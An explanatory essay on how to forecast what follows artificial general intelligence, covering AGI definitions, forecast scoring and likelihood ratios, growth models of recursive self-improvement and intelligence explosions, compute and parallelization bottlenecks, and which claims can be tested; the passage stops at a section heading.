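# Forecasting what follows AGI: how to reason about an event without precedent

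## What is a post-AGI trajectory, and how are forecasts normally tested?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most kinds of mental work about as well as a person can, rather than a single task such as playing chess. A post-AGI trajectory is the course that AI capability, and its effects on the economy and society, would take once such a system exists. Some researchers expect machines to overtake whole research institutes within months of AGI, while others expect decades of gradual change. People normally choose between rival forecasters by checking how their past forecasts turned out, but nobody has a track record on this subject because AGI would arrive only once and has no close precedent.

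### AGI, ASI and where AI stands

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) on how AI might develop beyond the human level, defines AGI as AI that performs roughly as well as the median human on most cognitive tasks. It defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as AI that outperforms large, well-organised groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. In the report's example, tens of thousands of experts work together on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and an ASI reliably does better in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build an ASI and give it the problem. A system that matched human experts on all tasks but didn't surpass them would fall between the two definitions.

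Neither definition has a precise boundary. The Legg-Hutter score underlies both. It is a theoretical measure that averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could generate, with more weight on the simpler ones. Genewein and colleagues use it to explain what "more intelligent" could mean on a continuous scale, not to measure actual systems.

Other definitions of AGI can move the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. It also lists stricter definitions, such as matching the best professionals at virtually everything, and definitions based on consequences, such as AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It cites a 2023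 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outdo humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Occupations consist of tasks, so much of that 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded.

Some people think AGI has already arrived. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how intelligent a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Anyone who cares mainly about generality can agree with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google that AGI came with those early models. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the term was fashionable, says today's systems still need far too much data and computing power to qualify.

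As of late 2026, AI systems are very strong but still uneven. Genewein and colleagues note that AI has written hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch (many of them in a form that a computer can check), moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics test FrontierMath but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era". Neither man gave a definition or a test, and researchers have not agreed on one. Genewein and colleagues consider current models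 superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

### Arrival, capability growth and social change

A forecast about AGI may concern when AGI arrives, how fast AI improves afterwards, or how fast society changes. Someone can be right about one of these and badly wrong about the others, and people often misunderstand each other in arguments because each side has a different one in mind.

The post-AGI trajectory is what happens after AGI arrives. It doesn't include the arrival date, which gets most of the attention. Genewein and colleagues set the date aside at the outset to look at what comes next.

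Researchers often call the growth of capability after AGI "takeoff". Sarma and colleagues describe a scale from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months to years, and slow if it takes decades or longer. People who expect a short transition generally base their view on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If this loop were strong enough to keep accelerating progress, it would cause an intelligence explosion. Sceptics reply that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight could keep superintelligence a decade or more away even after AI fully automates research.

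Social change also depends on factors such as regulation, factories, robots, and how willing firms and voters are to accept it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines a "slow takeoff" by economic output, as one in which the economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within one. Even this slow takeoff would mean faster growth than any in recorded history. Two people can therefore both predict a slow takeoff when one means decades of modest technical progress and the other means an economic upheaval.

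Sarma and colleagues put a middle stage, deployment, between the first existence of a capability and its effects on society. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 seem to disagree, but may both be correct. Capability could advance quickly inside a few laboratories while the economy barely changes, which worries some researchers because outsiders would see little of it. Capability could also advance slowly while businesses adopt each small gain immediately.

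### How forecasters earn a track record

Forecasters in most fields earn trust by answering many questions whose answers later become known. A prediction tournament puts the same questions to all its contestants and asks for a probability on each. *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions* (2023) gives a typical example from an August 2020 tournament, a question on whether Benjamin Netanyahu would cease to be prime minister of Israel before 1 January 2021. He did not, so the question resolved as "no" and the organisers could score everyone who had answered it.

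One test of a forecaster is calibration, the agreement between her stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If she is well calibrated, the events that she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. To be useful, she also has to give generally higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says "50%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

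The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, takes account of both. For a yes-or-no question, in the form that appears in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), it is

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. (Some researchers add up the squared errors for "yes" and "no" separately, which doubles all these figures. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024) has a scale of that kind, from 0 to 2.)

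Statisticians call such a score "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. For events that happen 90% of the time, a forecaster who says 90% can expect an average score of 0.09. Saying 60% worsens that to 0.18, and saying 100% worsens it to 0.10.

### What a single outcome can show

Suppose that Anna gives an event a 90% chance, Ben gives it 60%, and it happens. Anna's Brier score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. Ben's is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, which is sixteen times worse. This single result doesn't show that Anna understands the matter far better than Ben.

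The event is only weak evidence for Anna's number over Ben's. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence by how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. The event had a probability of 0.9 if Anna's number was right and 0.6 if Ben's was, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. An onlooker who started out thinking the two numbers equally credible should now favour Anna's by 60 to 40, only a small shift from even odds. If the event had not happened, the ratio would have been 0.4 / 0.1, or 4 to 1 in Ben's favour.

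With more questions the ratios multiply, provided that the questions are independent. Let Anna go on saying 90% and Ben 60%, and let such events really happen 90% of the time. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in Anna's favour by 1.5, and each one that fails to happen divides them by 4. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so the average gain per question is

0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25) ≈ 0.226.

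Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to ln(20) ≈ 3.00, and 3.00 / 0.226 is a little over 13, so it takes about 13 independent questions on average to favour Anna by 20 to 1. The 0.226 is also the expected gap between the two forecasters' log scores. The log score, a common alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, identifies this kind of gap as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

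Thirteen is a low figure, because Anna and Ben are 30 percentage points apart and Anna is exactly right. Real forecasters are much closer together. MacKay considers events with a true probability of one half and a forecaster who is always 10 points off. That forecaster has about a 16% chance of beating a rival who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and about a 2% chance over 400. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) points out that the score is subject to chance, so even perfect probabilities can score badly on a small set of cases.

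Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, reaches a similar result with a different method. In his model, a contestant whose typical error is 10 points beats a rival whose typical error is 15 points only about 75% of the time over 100 questions. In a large field, the winner need not be one of the best forecasters. MacKay, for example, won his mathematics department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds, and he concludes that he was probably lucky.

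A one-off event provides only one question for testing forecasters. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive in a particular year and another gives 60%. If it arrives that year, the odds that the first is the better forecaster rise by a factor of 1.5. Splitting the event into many questions adds less evidence than the number of questions suggests, because the answers would be correlated. A surprise that made one forecast about AI in 2030 wrong would probably make a dozen others wrong too.

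### Degrees of being unprecedented

Every event, including tomorrow's weather, is unique if described in enough detail. Forecasting depends on how many past cases resemble the new one in relevant ways, and this is a matter of degree.

Forecasts of a coin toss are easy to test because anyone can repeat the toss as often as they like under nearly identical conditions, and nobody disputes how the coin landed. Football forecasts are somewhat harder to test, since the same two teams never meet in quite the same form, but there are thousands of earlier matches to learn from. Large earthquakes are rare in any one place, so seismologists forecast many places and periods at once. The simulations in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compare forecasts over 2,000 to 20,000 cells, each representing one place and period with a one-in-a-thousand chance of an earthquake. Even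 the largest of those grids would contain only about 20 earthquakes, which is enough to begin a comparison.

A country leaving the euro is harder to forecast because none has ever done so. Other currency unions have broken up, including the rouble zone in the early 1990s and the Czech-Slovak union, which lasted only weeks in 1993. A forecaster can draw on a handful of such cases, all different from the euro in ways that may matter, and on a good deal of ordinary economics about banks and debts. The forecast could still be checked, because it would be clear whether the country had left.

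AGI has no direct precedent, because no earlier machine has matched people across most mental work. Informed people can even disagree about whether it has already happened, as the September claims about GPT-6 Astra show. Sarma and colleagues consider forecasting what follows AGI closer to the early days of climate projection, or to preparing for pandemics, where the events that matter are too rare to give forecasters regular feedback. They contrast it with weather forecasting and macroeconomics, where competing groups have refined their models over decades.

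Forecasts about the trajectory after AGI are even harder to test. A forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within two years cannot be tested until people agree that AGI has arrived, and Genewein and colleagues' definition of AGI would give a different arrival date from Sarma and colleagues'. Some parts of such a forecast are easier to test. A prediction of next year's score on a named benchmark can be checked directly, provided it specifies the software used with the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps.

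## Why can present data not decide between accounts of what follows AGI?

AI companies and outside researchers have more than a decade of data on AI progress, covering how much computing power companies used, how much of it better algorithms saved, and how many people worked on the problem. These data might seem able to show whether AGI would lead to an intelligence explosion or to something more gradual. The argument that they cannot has four premises:

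1. Humans did most of the AI research in the period that the data cover.
2. Rival models of AI progress agree closely about that period.
3. The models diverge once AI does most of the research.
4. An observation favours one model over another only if it is more probable under that model.

If all four are true, the existing data have likelihood ratios close to 1, so someone who began undecided between the models should still be almost undecided after studying the data. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit rival theories about equally well.

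Humans clearly did most of the research until recently. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu studied four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 and assumed that AI contributed no research labour. They consider this assumption very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. AI has done more of the work since then, so the argument weakens as new data come in. Jack Clark of Anthropic expects AI to take over all of the research, and writes in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that this would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future".

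### Two curves that begin together

Take some measure of AI capability that stands at 1 in year 0. One forecaster expects exponential growth at a rate of 0.5 a year, so that after t years the measure is e^(0.5t). Another expects hyperbolic growth along the curve

x = (1 − 0.05t)^(−10).

The hyperbola's growth rate also starts at 0.5, but it rises slowly at first, doubles by year 10 and becomes infinite in year 20.

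| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 2.87 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 18 | about 8,100 | 10 billion |

In year 2 the hyperbolic and exponential curves are less than 6% apart. If measurements of capability are typically off by about 20%, a reading exactly on the hyperbola that year is only 1.04 times as probable under hyperbolic growth as under exponential growth. For a reading on the hyperbola in year 5, the ratio is about 6. By year 10 a single reading is enough to tell the two apart, but capability has already risen a thousandfold by then.

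In both curves, capability x rises at a rate of 0.5 × x^p per year. The exponential has p = 1 and the hyperbola has p = 1.1, and that difference of 0.1 produces the gap between 8,100 and 10 billion.

Using a hyperbolic model doesn't require believing that growth will become infinite, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes it. People who use these models generally expect some limit to intervene before the date when the curve reaches infinity, and claim only that the curve fits better than an exponential over an important stretch. A good fit to the past doesn't show how long that stretch will last. In 1960, as Li, Gao and colleagues recall in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and calculated that it would become infinite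 on Friday 13 November 2026. The population was still finite when that date passed.

More precise data on past AI research would help much less than more precise readings would in the example. The example's two curves drift apart from the first day, so an observer with good enough instruments could tell them apart early. Models of AI research differ mainly over how strongly AI's own work feeds back into progress, but AI did almost none of the work up to 2024, so data from those years would look nearly the same whether the feedback is strong or weak.

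### From historical growth rates to an explosion condition

Most researchers in this field extend an equation rather than a curve. The economist Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. Applied to AI, and without a constant that doesn't matter here, it is

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ.

A is the quality of algorithms, measured for instance by how little computing power they need to reach a given level of performance. L is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. With λ = 0.79, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, so each further percentage gain takes more research than the last.

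Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithm quality, A^(φ−1) × L^λ. In steady growth this rate is constant, so the gain from more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

λ × (growth rate of L) = (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A).

Rearranged, this becomes

growth rate of A / growth rate of L = λ / (1 − φ).

If AI replaces the human researchers while computing power stays the same, better algorithms allow a company to run more AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for L gives dA/dt = A^(φ+λ), apart from a constant. Growth keeps accelerating if φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to λ / (1 − φ) > 1 when φ is below 1. The ratio of two historical growth rates, both from a time when humans did the research, therefore seems to show whether growth would keep accelerating with AI researchers.

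Suppose A tripled every year while L doubled. The continuous growth rates are ln(3) ≈ 1.10 and ln(2) ≈ 0.69, and their ratio is 1.58. By this reasoning, an intelligence explosion would follow once AI took over the research. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) explains the ratio without calculus, as the number of times software quality doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If software doubles more than once, the larger supply of AI researchers more than offsets the growing difficulty of improving it, and the next doubling comes sooner. Davidson and colleagues put the chance that software improvements alone could sustain acceleration at about 50%, leaving aside deliberate human action to slow AI down.

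Holding computing power fixed is a reasonable simplification over short periods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper, points out that a company can use improved software for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

Even a correct ratio isn't enough to predict when A becomes infinite. The values φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.79 produce a ratio of 1.58, and so do φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.32. Data on steady past growth can't distinguish between these pairs, but if growth starts from its old rate when AI takes over, A becomes infinite after about three years with the first pair and about eight years with the second.

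The ratio also holds exactly only while the growth rate of A is constant. A company that had just doubled its staff, for example, might not yet have seen the full effect on its algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), who derive the ratio in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think constant growth is a fair description of the past but don't expect it to last if recursive self-improvement takes hold.

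Estimates of the ratio fall on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares several estimates, including a new one based mainly on the cost of running AI models at a fixed level of performance.

| Where the data come from | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| AI running costs and training efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
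| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, another estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Only the range for language models is entirely above 1. Better data could narrow these ranges, so part of the uncertainty is ordinary measurement error. The next two difficulties would remain even if everyone agreed that the ratio was 1.58.

### Computing power as a bottleneck

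AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments, which take computing power. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no more chips, progress might stall because they couldn't run enough experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replace L in the equation with a combination of research labour and computing power. The outcome then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one can substitute for the other.

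If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computing power are substitutes. Researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments or running smaller ones, and the condition for an explosion remains φ + λ > 1. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and a fixed stock of chips caps useful research however many AI researchers there are. An explosion then requires φ > 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

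The elasticity estimate used 27 firm-years of data (a firm-year is one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. If companies respond strongly to such a price change, computing power and labor are probably easy to substitute for each other. This analysis gave an elasticity of 2.58, well above 1.

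Another specification assumed that the number of experiments near the size of the latest models matters more than the raw quantity of computing power. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing power became cheaper. Companies that keep buying something as its relative price rises probably can't do without it. With this specification, the same 27 firm-years gave an elasticity of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and at zero extra researchers would contribute nothing without extra experiments.

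Whether the ratio of 1.58 implies an explosion depends on the specification. It does if the elasticity is 2.58, but not if the elasticity is near zero, because φ is below 1.

Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research computing, so they set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of possible frontier experiments constant by assumption, which especially undermines the estimate of −0.10. The estimate of 2.58 is doubtful because adding model size to the analysis changed the result, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. Company records could resolve some of these problems, but they would still describe a few thousand human researchers choosing experiments, and the elasticity could be different for millions of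 AI researchers sharing the same chips.

Benjamin Jones reaches a similar difficulty in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models research as a set of complementary tasks, only some of which machines can do. In this model, the benefit of making AI better at its own tasks falls as it improves, because the tasks left to people limit overall progress.

This model shows why small amounts of automation reveal so little. Suppose AI is infinitely good at some share of the tasks and people spend all their time on the rest. If bottlenecks are as strict as possible, so that the least advanced task determines the overall speed, automating 5% of tasks makes research 1.05 times as fast. With a milder bottleneck (θ = −1 in Jones's notation), it makes research 1.11 times as fast. Few studies of research productivity could detect that difference. At 90% automation, however,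 research becomes 10 times as fast with the strict bottleneck and 100 times as fast with the milder one.

### A limit on parallel research

The standard equation also assumes that, for any λ above zero, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether from ten to twenty or from one billion to two billion. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. They would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

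Trammell adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Effective research input is then the smaller of the number of researchers available and the number who can work usefully with this technology. One obstacle in AI is that the steps of a training run must happen in order, so more chips allow more runs but don't shorten each one. Another is that a million AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work.

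He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back technology more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them has. If he is right, historical data contain little evidence about how many researchers can be coordinated. For example, a company with 1,000 researchers would have the same records whether its methods could accommodate at most 10,000 researchers or a million, because it never approached either number. If it then added ten million AI researchers, its effective research input would be 100 times as large with the higher limit as with the lower one.

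Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, grows about tenfold a year. At that pace, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers for the same money after little more than a year. They say it is unclear whether AI research is already slowing down as it gets harder, or whether automation will first make it much more productive.

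The outcome depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps up with the supply of researchers, the standard result holds. If it grows more slowly than the supply of researchers but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely. Trammell thinks some kind of explosion is still probable. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share all their records, which may bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. But copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

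He judges that the limit has seldom mattered in the past, but he offers no measurement to support this. If some large laboratories did run into the limit, their records might contain more evidence about it than he supposes.

### What the other 2026 models assume

Several more models appeared in 2026, and their conclusions differ largely because of assumptions about conditions that nobody has observed.

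*Which feedback loops to include.* *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector helps research in others, and extra output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produce a singularity (infinite growth) within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

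Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software speeds up software progress by 0.8% and hardware progress by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.8% and software progress by 0.3%. Software progress alone would slow down because 0.8 is below 1. But if both improve by 1%, each speeds up by 1.1%, and growth accelerates. The cross-effect of 0.3 matters most when AI does the research in both sectors, so past data from human research may be a poor guide to it.

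Tadepalli divides AI progress into two parts: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion requires both to improve quickly. Without new capabilities, the tasks left to humans hold up progress, and without greater efficiency, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli drew values for six uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and 49% of the draws produced an explosion. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose to cover the published evidence and because the model omits the computing power that experiments use. The most informative input is the speed of efficiency gains. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for this input produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

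Cunningham and colleagues ask instead how much an improved model raises research productivity. In their rough calibration, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, makes research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since companies began to use coding agents, though they think the figure is rising. They also think a narrower acceleration is possible, in which AI rapidly improves at optimising algorithms but not at the messier tasks that matter to the wider economy.

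The appendix by Cunningham and colleagues gives a clear example of two formulas that can fit the same data but predict different futures. Researchers usually treat capability as algorithm quality (A) times training computing power (T). Suppose instead that algorithms help only when there is enough computing power to exploit them, so that capability is the smaller of A and T, times T. With A = 50 and T = 100, both formulas give 5,000, and they agree whenever A is below T. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000 while T remains at 100, the usual formula gives 100,000 and the alternative gives 10,000. Under the alternative, further improvements to algorithms achieve nothing until more chips arrive. Cunningham and colleagues regard the evidence that larger models have benefited more from new algorithms as conclusive against the usual formula, so data can partly settle the question, but this evidence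 doesn't show how severe the limit would be.

In the standard equation, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this happens because the equation raises A to a fixed power. If progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), growth outruns every exponential but stays finite at every date. A curve of this kind can start at the same rate of 0.5 as the two curves in the table and pass between them, with values of 2.86 in year 2, 657 in year 10 and 2.2 million in year 18. It is still finite in year 20.

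Ord also examines the generation time, the time it takes to get from one AI system to an improved successor. If this time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, so growth cannot become infinite by then. He takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI runs the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If no doubling could take less than a month, the acceleration would end just before the four years were up, and speed would then double every month.

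Li and colleagues find the same result in a model with a fixed delay before new AI systems join the research. They set the ratio λ / (1 − φ) to 1.386, a published estimate with a 90% interval of 0.727 to 2.094. Without a delay, a software level that initially doubles about every four and a half months becomes infinite after about 17 months. With any fixed delay it stays finite, but it can still grow extremely fast. With a three-month delay, its logarithm doubles about every six months. Past data show how long human teams took to develop the next system, but not how much AI could shorten that time.

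Broad agreement between these models would be weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent models. They use many of the same estimates, and Trammell, Whitfill and Wu also helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

### Does the argument condemn all extrapolation?

Present data cannot decide between accounts of what follows AGI because particular quantities that have little effect while humans do the research could have a large one once AI does it. A forecast of next year's test scores usually involves no such change in conditions, so trends may serve it well. This argument is more specific than the point that infinitely many curves fit any finite set of data, which nobody should accept as a reason to reject a forecast, since it would count equally against predicting tomorrow's sunrise.

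Choosing the simplest continuation of the data doesn't settle the question, because there are two. One extends the trend in A, so that algorithms keep tripling in quality every year. The other assumes that the equation still holds, with the same φ and λ, when AI replaces human researchers, in which case the ratio of 1.58 produces an explosion. Both extend the same history, but they contradict each other once AI does the research. The equation is the better guide if it describes the real causes of progress, which is what the disputes over computing power and parallel research are about.

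Data can also count against an explosion more easily than for one. Trammell grants that in his model too, recursive self-improvement with fixed inputs won't explode if algorithm quality has grown more slowly than research input. If A grew by 50% a year while L doubled, for example, the ratio would be about 0.58, and progress would slow once AI researchers had to sustain it on a fixed number of chips. A ceiling on parallel work or a shortage of experiments could only slow it further. A ratio above 1 is therefore necessary for this kind of explosion but not sufficient.

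This asymmetry gives sceptics a real but limited opportunity. The central estimates for language models and computer vision are above 1, so the data haven't yet ruled out acceleration. Even a ratio below 1 would apply only to software improvements of the kind in the historical data. Feedback through chips and the wider economy, as in the network model of Davidson and colleagues, could still produce acceleration. So could AI researchers with much better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue, a possibility that Trammell himself raises.

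Experiments could weaken the argument further by creating conditions that are missing from the historical record. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, which would address the disagreement between the elasticities of 2.58 and −0.10. Both proposals depend on researchers being able to measure some of the disputed quantities before AI takes over most research.

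Even data from the beginning of a takeover could be misleading. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, warns that gains over a few generations of systems don't imply sustained acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues describe one way early gains could run out. If a training process has two equally costly parts and AI can improve only one of them, progress may look rapid for a while, but the total cost cannot fall by more than half.

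Li and colleagues calculate how soon after acceleration begins an ideal observer could recognise it. The observer sees every new idea as it arrives, knows the initial rate, and has to decide whether ideas are coming at a constant rate or at a rate that rises by a known proportion with each one. For an error rate of 5%, the observer needs at least roughly 3.19 / ℓ^(2/3) ideas, where ℓ is the increase in the logarithm of the rate per idea. If each idea improves AI by 1%, this is about 130 ideas, and around 60% of the expected time to the explosion still remains after them. If each idea doubles AI's capability, the formula gives about eight ideas, but less than 9% of the expected time remains after nine.

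Real observers would do worse, because they see published papers and new products rather than ideas, and they don't know in advance how strong the acceleration will be. Li and colleagues prove that if the acceleration could be arbitrarily weak, no test with a fixed number of ideas can guarantee detection. The calculation also starts when the acceleration begins. Before then, ideas arrive at the same rate under both hypotheses, so observing more of them gives a likelihood ratio of exactly 1.

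### Three senses of "cannot be tested"

People who say that nobody can test claims about what follows AGI may have any of three different problems in mind: the relevant events haven't happened yet, they will happen only once, or the claims are too vague for any event to contradict.

AI does not yet do most AI research, so no one can measure whether progress speeds up when it does. If that happens and someone measures the rate of progress, the question will have an answer. The underdetermination argument is about claims of this kind, and its conclusion is only that they can't be settled now.

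A more lasting problem is that we would observe the transition only once. Several companies might automate their research at about the same time, but they would use similar methods and chips and learn from one another, so they would hardly count as independent cases. A single outcome could still discredit a model that had given it a tiny probability, but even if a model were correct, one outcome might not reveal the true values of its parameters. In the model of Li and colleagues, when each idea doubles capability and the ratio is 1.386, the explosion comes after 19 months on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 months. The same parameters could therefore easily produce an explosion after 12 months or after 26.

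Some other claims are untestable only because they are vague. "AI progress will eventually become explosive" has no date and no measure of progress, so no amount of slow growth contradicts it. Giving a probability distribution for the date makes the claim testable. In an example from Li and colleagues, the ratio is uncertain, with a range that matches the published interval. If the ratio is above 1, the median wait for an explosion is about 17 months, and there is a 7.4% chance that it takes more than ten years. Ten years of fully automated research without an explosion would therefore be about 13 times as likely with a ratio of 1 or less as with a ratio above 1.

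Hyperbolic models need similar care. As Ord says, a model can be useful even if it applies only for a limited time. But if its supporters don't say in advance how long they expect the curve to hold, they can explain any later slowdown as the point where the model stopped applying.

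## Which claims can be tested before AGI arrives?

The underdetermination argument becomes weaker as AI does more of the research. If AI takes over gradually, people can observe most of the transition before it is complete. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has divided the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Rival accounts of what follows AGI should imply different rates of progress as those ratings rise. If AI's work feeds back strongly into progress, progress should speed up noticeably by the time AI does half the tasks, but if computing power is the real constraint, it should speed up very little.

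A long-range forecast is also easier to test when it comes with nearer-term predictions. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, credits the company for making a prediction at all but wishes it were more precise and came with intermediate predictions. Redwood's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* therefore works out what would have to happen before then for the forecast to be on course.

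### Which observations help

An observation helps to decide between two accounts only if they implied different probabilities for it beforehand. Suppose that feedback from AI research is strong in one account and weak in another, and that an observer finds the two equally credible. A new model then sets a record on a mathematics test. If the record had a 95% chance under the strong-feedback account and a 90% chance under the weak-feedback account, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The observer's confidence in strong feedback rises from 50% to about 51%, however impressive the record is.

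Suppose AI capability improves for a year at twice its old rate, although computing power grows no faster than before. If this had a 40% chance under the strong-feedback account and a 10% chance under the weak-feedback account, the likelihood ratio is 4, and an onlooker's confidence in strong feedback rises from 50% to 80%. If the rate doesn't double, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 in favour of weak feedback, and confidence in strong feedback falls from 50% to 40%.

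Measurement errors weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose that investigators report a doubling 80% of the time when there is one and 20% of the time when there isn't. The chance of a reported doubling is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44 under strong feedback and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 under weak feedback. The ratio of these chances falls from 4 to 1.7, so after such a report the onlooker should give strong feedback a probability of 63% rather than 80%.

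### Measured acceleration at Anthropic

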